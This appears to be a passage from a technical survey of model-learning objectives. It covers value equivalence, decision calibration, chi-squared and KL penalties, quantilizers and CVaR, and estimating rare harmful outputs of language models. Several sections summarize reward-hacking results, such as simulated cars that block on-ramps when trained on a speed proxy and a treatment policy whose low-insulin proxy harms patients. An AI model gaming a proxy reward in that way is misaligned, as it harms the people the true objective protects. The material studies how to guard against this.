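The score for pedestrians doubled without lowering the scores for roads or trees, though 0.13 is still poor. However, most of the gain in average utility came from changing how labels were chosen, not from the new objective. The ordinary network had an average utility of 0.619 when it gave each pixel its most probable label. Choosing the label with the highest expected utility raised this to 0.676 without retraining, and the new objective raised it only to 0.685. A developer who knows the utilities should therefore try using them to choose actions before changing how the model learns, although this works only if the model still has the information needed for the decision.

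### Models that get the values right

In reinforcement learning, a model can leave out anything that doesn't affect future reward. A value function v gives the total reward expected from each state onward. Planning methods improve their estimate of it step by step with the Bellman update:

(updated v)(s) = average of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. The average depends on the policy, which chooses the actions, and on the model, which predicts what follows. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

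The more policies and functions a model has to match, the fewer models qualify. If it has to match all of them, only the true model is left. Grimm and colleagues also calculate how much freedom remains. With S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions, the acceptable models vary in at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

dimensions. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. Matching four policies, each of which always takes a different action, is enough to match every policy, because each update is a weighted average of theirs. Requiring the right updates for ten value functions under all policies still leaves up to 36,000 dimensions free.

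In one example, maximum likelihood leads the agent to choose the wrong action. There are three states, and each arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. In state 1, the agent chooses between actions A and B. The model cannot represent action A correctly because it must give states 1 and 3 the same probability.

| | A leads to states 1, 2, 3 | B leads to states 1, 2, 3 |
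|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Closest to value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The agent should choose A, which returns to state 1 more often and earns 0.714 per step in the long run. If it plans with the maximum likelihood model, it chooses B, which earns 0.625. If it plans with the model trained on values, it chooses A, even though that model's forward KL divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs 40% of the time. The maximum likelihood model's divergence for A is 0.42 nats.

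Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and trained them on data from random actions. The tasks included moving between four rooms, catching a falling ball with a paddle, and balancing a pole on a cart. The models trained on values earned more reward than those trained by maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was tightest. A direct test would hold capacity fixed and change the objective. These experiments are much closer to that than Lambert and colleagues' experiments, but the tasks were small and had a single known reward.

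### Measuring distortion in value

Rate-distortion theory describes the least information a compressed description must keep to hold its average error, called the distortion, below a limit. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) apply it to an agent that is uncertain about its environment and has too little capacity to learn all of it. They minimize the mutual information between the true environment and the simplified one, subject to a limit D on the expected distortion. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two environments' Bellman updates, over all states and the chosen policies and value functions.

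This method still uses mutual information to measure the size of the description, but it measures error in value when the agent uses that description. The distortion is the largest error across all states, so a large error counts in full however rarely the agent visits the state where it occurs. At the plant, an hour with the warning light on would count as much as any other hour.

Their agent repeats a short cycle. It draws a possible environment from its current beliefs, compresses it, acts as well as possible for the compressed version and updates its beliefs. Over K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most

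√( Γ K R(D) ) + 2KH√D

R(D) is the information that the compressed environment must keep, and Γ limits how much regret the agent incurs for each unit of information it gains. The last term is the regret added by simplifying the environment. For episodes of ten steps, D must be at most 0.000025 to keep this added regret below 0.1 per episode.

Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the benefit with an environment made up of many separate problems, where the nth problem can give a reward of at most 1/n per step. An agent trying to identify the whole environment would spend effort on all of them, while their agent can ignore those with negligible rewards. The result is theoretical and assumes that Γ has an upper limit, which they leave for later work to prove.

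### Objectives that can hide an accident

Training a model for its effect on decisions can make it a worse description of danger. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on the same objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of expected reward. In an environment with chance outcomes, the best model under this objective gives each possible course of events a probability proportional to

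(true probability) × (total reward)

Suppose 1% of journeys end in an accident with a total reward of 1, while the rest earn 100. The model would show accidents in only 0.01% of journeys. To counter this optimism, the policy's training reward includes a penalty for events that the model makes more likely than they are. The lower bound remains valid, and the optimism can help the agent explore. But a safety engineer who read the accident rate from the model would underestimate it a hundredfold.

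*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker et al., 2025) identifies a related fault in the kind of loss that MuZero uses. Suppose the next state has a value of 0 with probability 99% and −100 with probability 1%. Training draws one next state from the model and squares the difference between its value and that of the real next state. The true model has an average loss of 198, because its own randomness adds to that of the environment. A model that always predicts a state with a value of −1 has an average loss of only 99. This model gets the average value right but omits the 1% chance of −100. The paper proposes corrections that remove this bias.

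### When the goal changes

All these methods need to know in advance what the model is for. This is a serious objection, because a model trained for one goal may drop exactly what someone would need in order to notice that the goal was wrong. In the three-state example, suppose engineers later discover that state 2 or state 3 damages the machine:

| Goal | Right action | Maximum likelihood model | Model trained on values |
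|---|---|---|---|
| Reach state 1 | A | B | A |
| Avoid state 2 | B | B | A |
| Avoid state 3 | A | A | B |

The model trained on values gives correct results only for the goal it was trained on. If an engineer used it to check action A for side effects, it would predict that A never leads to state 2, when A leads there 40% of the time. The maximum likelihood model gives correct results for both new goals because its training spreads errors without regard to reward.

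A mistake in the utilities has the same effect. If the plant's owner put the cost of a disaster at 10,000, too low for the warning light to matter, an objective based on regret would not penalize dropping the link. Correcting the cost later would not restore the link.

Experiments with MuZero give this objection some support. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training loss as a form of value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on pole balancing, 30 on a simulated lunar landing and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then tested how well each agent's model predicted the total reward of various policies. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and their errors grew as the policies differed more from the one that had collected the data.

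MuZero performs well despite this because it searches mainly among actions its policy already makes likely, where the model is more accurate. That protects its performance on the original task but limits how far planning can improve the policy. The experiment doesn't show that the value objective caused the errors. A model trained to predict observations would probably also do worse on behaviour missing from its data.

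*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) tested whether MuZero benefits from learning to predict more than reward. It added objectives such as reconstructing images or predicting the model's own future internal states. The image version also penalized the error on the worst pixel, because the average error alone could favor the parts that are easy to predict. The extra objectives improved scores on unseen levels of 16 video games, where the layout changed but the goal stayed largely the same. They helped less when a robot arm had to learn tasks with new reward functions.

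### The case for KL when uses are unknown

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues themselves say that ignoring the loss is probably reasonable when it is unknown. The KL bound on regret applies to every decision with finite stakes, though it is loose when the stakes are high, whereas value equivalence gives no guarantee outside the chosen policies and value functions. Including every possible policy and value function doesn't help, because then only the true model qualifies and no simplification is possible. KL divergence doesn't require a list of uses, which makes it appealing for a general-purpose language model, whose developer can't list its future uses.

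KL divergence is neutral only in that nobody has to choose the utilities. It still gives fixed weights to possible decisions, and if the future uses are unknown, they may not match those weights.

A developer who knows only some of the important decisions can therefore do better by adding a utility term to log loss than by replacing log loss. Cobb and colleagues' objective does this, and in their experiment accuracy on the less important classes hardly fell. With a tighter capacity limit, protecting the known decisions would presumably reduce accuracy elsewhere by more.

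### Protecting a class of decisions

Some researchers look for guarantees that cover many decisions at once. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, define a family of measures called H-divergences. Let H(P) be the expected loss of the best action when outcomes follow P. One member of the family is

H( (P + Q)/2 ) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

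It is large when no single action works well for both distributions. A modeller considering several decisions can calculate it for each one. With log loss, it becomes the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

A small H-divergence guarantees that some policy is nearly optimal under both P and Q, but the policy that is optimal under Q may still do badly under P. In the plant example, the best policy for the mixture of the models with and without the link is to shut down when the light is on. This policy has no regret if the link exists and a regret of 0.98 if it doesn't, so the H-divergence is 0.49. Yet an operator who relies on the model without the link has a regret of 19 if the link exists. H-divergence is better suited to its original purpose, testing whether two datasets differ in a way that matters, than to deciding which links to delete.

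#### Decision calibration

Full calibration, where every forecast probability matches how often the outcome occurs, is hard to achieve with many possible outcomes, because the number of different forecasts grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) requires only what decision makers with a limited number of options need. The forecasts must correctly predict the average loss of a decision rule, for every loss in a chosen class and every rule that would be the best way to act on the forecasts under some loss in that class.

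This gives two guarantees. Decision makers know in advance what average loss to expect, and they can't do better by switching to a rule designed for someone else's losses. The proof of the second is short:

actual loss of own rule = predicted loss of own rule ≤ predicted loss of other rule = actual loss of other rule

The amount of data this requires grows polynomially with the number of options and outcomes, and a developer can adjust an existing model's forecasts instead of retraining it.

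But the guarantee covers only rules that use the forecasts. At the plant, a model that gives disaster a probability of 0.00002 every hour is perfectly calibrated for every decision. The operator can use its forecasts to correctly calculate the average loss from always running the plant, but not to find out that watching the light would reduce that loss. A model can therefore be decision-calibrated even if it omits a useful dependency.

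#### Omniprediction

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) adds a comparison with rules that use the original observations. The modeller chooses a class of losses and a class of comparison rules. A model is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the class, acting on its forecasts is at most ε worse than the best comparison rule for that loss. Users can therefore choose a loss from the class after training.

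Gopalan and colleagues show that a condition called multicalibration is enough for a wide class of losses, including the plant operator's loss once it is scaled to between 0 and 1. Multicalibration requires that, among cases with the same forecast, outcomes are almost uncorrelated with every comparison rule. A training procedure can look for a rule that still correlates with the model's errors, correct the forecasts and repeat until it finds none.

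If "shut down when the light is on" is one of the comparison rules, a model without the link can fail this test even if the developer doesn't know the utilities, including how bad a disaster would be. This largely answers the objection about unknown goals, though someone must still think to include the light.

The main drawback is that the tolerance must be very small. On the scaled loss, an ε of 0.01 allows the operator to lose 10,000 more per hour than with the comparison rule. To rule out a regret of 19, ε has to be below 0.000019. Multicalibration also weights each group of cases by its frequency. The light is on in 0.1% of hours, and the model without the link underestimates the risk in those hours by about 0.02, so the remaining covariance is only 0.00002. A tolerance above that would let the model pass, and a stricter one helps only if there is enough data to detect the difference,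 here at least tens of thousands of hours.

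## Objectives that protect rare cases

A developer who can't quantify the harm of a disaster may still be sure that the hours with the warning light on should count for more in training than their share of the data. That is enough to justify changing the objective, most simply by multiplying the loss in those hours by a weight.

### Weights on rare contexts

If a context makes up a fraction f of the data and gets a weight of w, while everything else has a weight of 1, its share of the total weight is

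wf / (wf + 1 − f)

Sampling records from that context w times as often has the same effect on average. The drawback is a noisier objective. The last column below gives the number of equally weighted records that would produce an equally precise average, (Σw)² / Σw². The plant's data cover 50,000 hours, and the light is on in 50 of them.

| Weight on hours with the light on | Their share of the total | Equivalent number of records |
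|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 46,300 |
| 100 | 9% | 5,500 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 200 |

Repeating 50 hours a thousand times adds no information. Those hours contain one disaster on average, so whatever weight they are given, the estimated risk could easily be 0%, 2% or 4%. A large network may also memorize the copies.

Giving a context more weight does no harm elsewhere if the model has enough capacity to fit every context separately. In a smaller model, improving the fit in one context can worsen it in others. In the earlier distillation example, the small student trained with forward KL warned 9.1% of the time in every context. Giving the dangerous tenth of contexts a weight of 9 raises this rate to 45% in safe and dangerous contexts alike.

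The choice of which records to weight also matters. In the model that has room for either the light's link to disasters or the link between the two fair variables, weighting all records with the light on can't preserve the first link, because disasters are uncommon even then. Its mutual information never rises above 0.0074 nats, while that of the other link stays at 0.37. Weighting only the disasters preserves the first link once the weight exceeds about 7,000. But the fitted model then puts the risk with the light on at 99.3% instead of 2%, so users have to divide the odds by 7,000 before using it.

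### Divergences that punish large ratios

Weights require a list of contexts. A divergence that reacts strongly when one model makes an outcome many times as likely as the other needs no list. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio:

χ²(P||Q) = Σ Q(x) ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 )² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

The Rényi divergences form a family with an adjustable order α:

D_α(P||Q) = ln( Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

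The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the maximum ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is one of the two terms that add up to Chan and Darwiche's distance.

Suppose fine-tuning a language model either makes a common reply more common or makes a very rare reply less rare.

| Change from the base model | KL | Rényi, α = 2 | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
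|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.082 nats | 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.082 nats | 4.6 | 100 | 10,000 |

KL divergence treats the two changes as equal, while chi-squared makes the second about 600 times as large.

If all the marginals stay the same, dropping the link between the fair variables is about 2,700 times worse by KL than dropping the light's link to disasters, but only 32 times worse by chi-squared (0.64 against 0.020). The maximum ratio reverses the ranking, at 1,000 for dropping the light's link against 1.8 for dropping the other. But a light that predicted a harmless click equally well would get the same scores, because none of these measures accounts for stakes. Chi-squared also doesn't help with slight dependencies, because for a small shift it is about twice the KL divergence and so shrinks just as fast.

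### What a chi-squared penalty guarantees

Chi-squared can limit expected harm even when harm has no upper limit. Let h be the harm from an output, π₀ the base model and π the adjusted one. The increase in expected harm is

Σ π₀(y) ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ) ( h(y) − average h under π₀ )

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√χ²(π||π₀) × (standard deviation of h under π₀)

Kwa and colleagues showed with a heavy-tailed construction that KL divergence has no such bound. The reward in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising its mean from 1.5 to about 150 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 29,000. In the version with a threshold of one billion, the minimum is 10 trillion. The chi-squared bound fails only if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

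Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a related guarantee for an agent trained on a proxy, a reward that only approximates what its designers want. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ) / ρ

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 1, but a proxy gain of 1 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25.

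Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty also limits how much more likely any single behaviour can become. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β can multiply an output's probability by about exp(R/β). With the chi-squared term, the factor is at most roughly 1 + R/β. With β at 0.05, the one-in-a-million behaviour that grew to 99.8% of outputs under the KL penalty alone would appear in about 18 outputs per million under the combined penalty.

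#### Tests in fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues built this penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They changed one line of code, replacing DPO's ln z with z + ln z, where z is the ratio of the new probability to the old. They trained a billion-parameter model to summarize posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline.

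| Penalty weight β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the noise at the usual setting (first row). The new penalty does far better when training goes on too long or β is too small, partly because it is stronger at the same β and so kept the model closer to where it started.

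Other tests gave mixed results. When Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a weak reward model and scored it with a stronger one, the best chi-squared setting reached 16.94 and the best KL setting 16.81. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered that to 9.16, so having some penalty mattered much more than which one. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) found that chi-squared beat KL in 54% of comparisons on summaries but only 34% on dialogue. The paper was promoting a rival penalty, which won both comparisons. It also found that chi-squared trained stably only in a narrow range of β, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found chi-squared less sensitive to β than KL. All three groups measured average quality, so none of them tested how well chi-squared keeps rare behaviours rare,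 which is its main attraction.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer puts a limit on the ratio directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it for agents whose utility function leaves out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works as follows:

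1. Choose a base distribution over actions, such as what people normally do.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability.

A quantilizer divides the base probability of each action it keeps by q, as the formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, regardless of what the harm is or how wrong the utility function is. If q is 1%, an action with a base probability of one in a million can have a probability of at most one in 10,000. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is 4.6 nats. An agent limited only to that much KL divergence could take the same action 38% of the time.

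The guarantee depends on how good the base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, but leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. A LessWrong post, *when to use quantilization*, assumes that the reward function doesn't overlook mistakes the teachers themselves often make. If it does overlook them, imitating the teachers' best-scoring behaviour can make those mistakes more common. The limit also has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that picks from the top half at each of 20 steps could make some sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

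*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers as an inefficient safeguard because they restrict all of an agent's planning, whether safe or not. This is a serious drawback for an agent meant to find plans people would almost never think of, but it matters less where ordinary good performance is enough.

### Optimizing for bad cases

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the action, or the model, with the smallest loss under the worst distribution near the data:

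minimize over a: the maximum of E_R[ loss(a) ] over all R with D(R, P) ≤ C

P is the data distribution and C is the radius. If D is KL divergence, the inner maximum is the worst case that Watson and Holmes used to test a decision.

Limiting the ratio R(x)/P(x) to 1/α instead gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a loss L it equals

CVaR = min over c of [ c + E[ max(L − c, 0) ] / α ]

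where the best c is the loss at which the worst fraction begins. A quantilizer is the mirror image, since its expected utility is the average of the best fraction q.

Suppose the plant operator looks at the worst 0.1% of hours:

| Policy | Average cost | CVaR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 20 | 20,000 |
| Shut down when the light is on | 1 | 1,000 |
| Always shut down | 1,000 | 1,000 |

CVaR rules out always running. But a permanent shutdown scores as well as watching the light, so under CVaR alone the link between light and disaster is worth nothing. Adding a small multiple of CVaR to the average cost works much better. With a multiple of 0.01, the operator's best score is 220 without the link and 11 with it, so the link is worth 209 instead of 19.

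The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues can also be read as robust optimization. It holds for every true reward with the given correlation, so maximizing its lower bound guards against the least favourable one. They tested this in a traffic simulation where the true reward was shorter journeys and the proxy was average speed. When trained on speed alone, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With the chi-squared penalty, it rose to −1,150, close to the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward itself.

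The penalty in that experiment compared how often the policies reached each situation and took each action there. This choice mattered more than which divergence the penalty used. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded spending less on insulin, and slightly smaller doses gradually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. With either divergence, penalizing only differences in dose probabilities gave a true reward no better than the base policy's −72,600. Penalizing differences in the situations reached gave −47,600 with chi-squared and −48,900 with KL.

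Worst-case training is also of limited use in large networks that fit every training record almost perfectly. Such a network has almost no loss even on the worst records, so the objective has little left to reduce. The network's failures appear only on new data.

### Objections to protecting the tail

Objectives that protect rare cases can also cause excessive caution. An operator whose model lacks the link, and who minimizes CVaR at 0.1%, shuts the plant down every hour, which costs 980 more per hour than always running. At any α above 2%, the same operator would never shut down. The data can't determine the right α, although combining CVaR with average cost makes the choice less drastic. Choosing a divergence poses the same difficulty. KL balls can be too wide to be useful, but Kruse and colleagues show that balls based on chi-squared and its relatives can be too narrow. Around a lognormal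 model, the heaviest-tailed alternatives in these narrower balls are lognormal models with a slightly larger variance, so someone worried about a very different tail would be falsely reassured.

*Sensitivity to outliers.* A record with a very high loss may be a rare event that the model has yet to learn, or a typing error. If one hour in a thousand at the plant has a wrong entry, an objective that uses only the 0.1% of records with the highest loss could train the model mostly on errors. Choosing the protected contexts in advance avoids much of this, because an hour's weight then depends on the light rather than on its loss. Inspecting the highest-loss records by hand also helps.

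Some robust methods still work when the data contain outliers. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, study how to estimate average revenue without being too optimistic, when revenue is never negative but occasionally enormous. A single observation above roughly nΔ makes the ordinary average of n observations too high by Δ or more. A worst case based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, lowers that average by at most a fixed amount, so one very high observation can still make the estimate too high. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation overcorrects, because the outlier also inflates the standard deviation. They prove that the worst case over a KL ball is the least cautious estimate that still keeps the chance of overestimating acceptably low in large samples. The outliers in this result are high revenues, so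 the worst case moves probability away from them. When losses have no upper limit, the worst case moves probability towards the outliers instead.

If there is no limit on stakes, a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of a harm of 10²⁰ adds 100,000 to the expected harm, which outweighs everything else that happens at the plant in an hour. Anyone could then determine the decision by imagining something worse. The maximum ratio has a similar weakness, as in the meteorite example for Chan and Darwiche's distance.

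One reply is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but the result then depends on how people divide up the risks. If a plant has a thousand separate faults, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster, the threshold could exclude every fault even though the total risk is about one in 2,000. Limiting the utilities, or the weight that any one case can have, is more consistent, though someone must choose the limit. The objection has little force for the warning light, because the chance of a disaster is 2% whenever the light is on, and a plant that never watched the light would have a disaster about every six years.

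### Relationships missing from the data

If the recorded hours contain no disaster, neither weights nor worst cases can supply one, so the relationship has to come from somewhere else.

Engineers can construct examples, perhaps by simulating a fault that turns on the light. These examples need not closely resemble the missing cases. In the weather experiments, models trained on strong cyclones in one ocean predicted them much better in another. However, if half the simulated hours with the light on end in disaster, the model will learn a risk of 50% unless someone corrects the odds, as they must when using weights. The simulation also covers only faults its designers thought of.

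Objectives can also build in causal knowledge. Suppose an engineer knows that the light responds to dangerous pressure, and expresses this as if 100 earlier hours with the light on had included two disasters. After 50 real hours with the light on and no disaster, the estimated risk is 2/150, or 1.3%. The operator still shuts down, because a shutdown is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%. This wastes an average of 1 per hour if the engineer is wrong and saves 19 if the engineer is right, so it is worthwhile if the engineer has more than a 5% chance of being right. The data are unlikely to settle the matter, since it would take 1,900 safe hours with the light on, or more than 200 years of operation, to bring the estimate down to 0.1%.

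### Measuring rare failures directly

Developers can also test whether the finished model behaves safely in rare cases, but plain sampling requires many trials. If n trials produce no failures, developers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single trial can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model gave 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. Another model judged the replies, which could inflate these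 figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe.

To need fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample k replies from it and compute

(1/k) Σ ( p(x)/q(x) ) × (1 if x is harmful, otherwise 0)

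where p is the original model's probability for the reply and q the unsafe version's. A harmful reply that the unsafe version makes a thousand times as likely counts as a thousandth of a reply. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The estimates depended heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but for a paraphrase it was 19%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts. Still, Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70% fairly accurately. If a fraction s of requests carry a risk above some level, the chance of meeting at least one such request in n requests is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The method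 needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) considers even smaller probabilities, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It estimates how often a random input makes a small transformer rank a particular token first, and checks the estimates against more than four billion samples. Methods that search for such inputs often found none and returned zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations usually overestimated the probability. The paper's own method approaches the event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so nine stages with a probability of one in ten give one in a billion. It had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

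Their method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, but the method that overestimates did best when underestimates were penalized more. Log loss instead penalizes overestimates more. For a small true probability p, a tenfold underestimate adds about 1.4p nats and a tenfold overestimate about 6.7p. The Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier work on this problem used, reverses those two numbers and drops the factor p, so rarer events count as much as common ones. This makes it better suited to a safety audit, except that it becomes infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu modify it to stay finite.

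Both approaches estimate failure rates for inputs that someone has chosen or described. If none of those inputs mentions the warning light, a model that gives the wrong advice every time the light comes on can still have an estimated failure rate close to zero.
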